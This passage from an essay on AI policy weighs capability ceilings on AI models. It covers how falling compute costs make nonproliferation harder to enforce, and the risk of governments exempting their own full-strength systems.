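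Enforcing a universal ceiling would also become a bigger job as training became cheaper, which is Helen Toner's objection to nonproliferation. If the computation needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, the number of chips required would drop from 35,000 to about 430 after four years and 16 after seven. The ceiling would be least oppressive in its first few years, and defences that still work after it fails would have to be built in that time.

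Governments might instead require ceilings only on assistants sold to the public and exempt their own. This would be much easier to agree on, and it would stop many lone attackers. But states would then hold full-strength superintelligence, and citizens would have to trust their governments not to use it against them. Zuckerberg's letter warns against either a company or a government being the sole owner. Rival states with full-strength versions might restrain one another abroad, but that would not protect their citizens at home.
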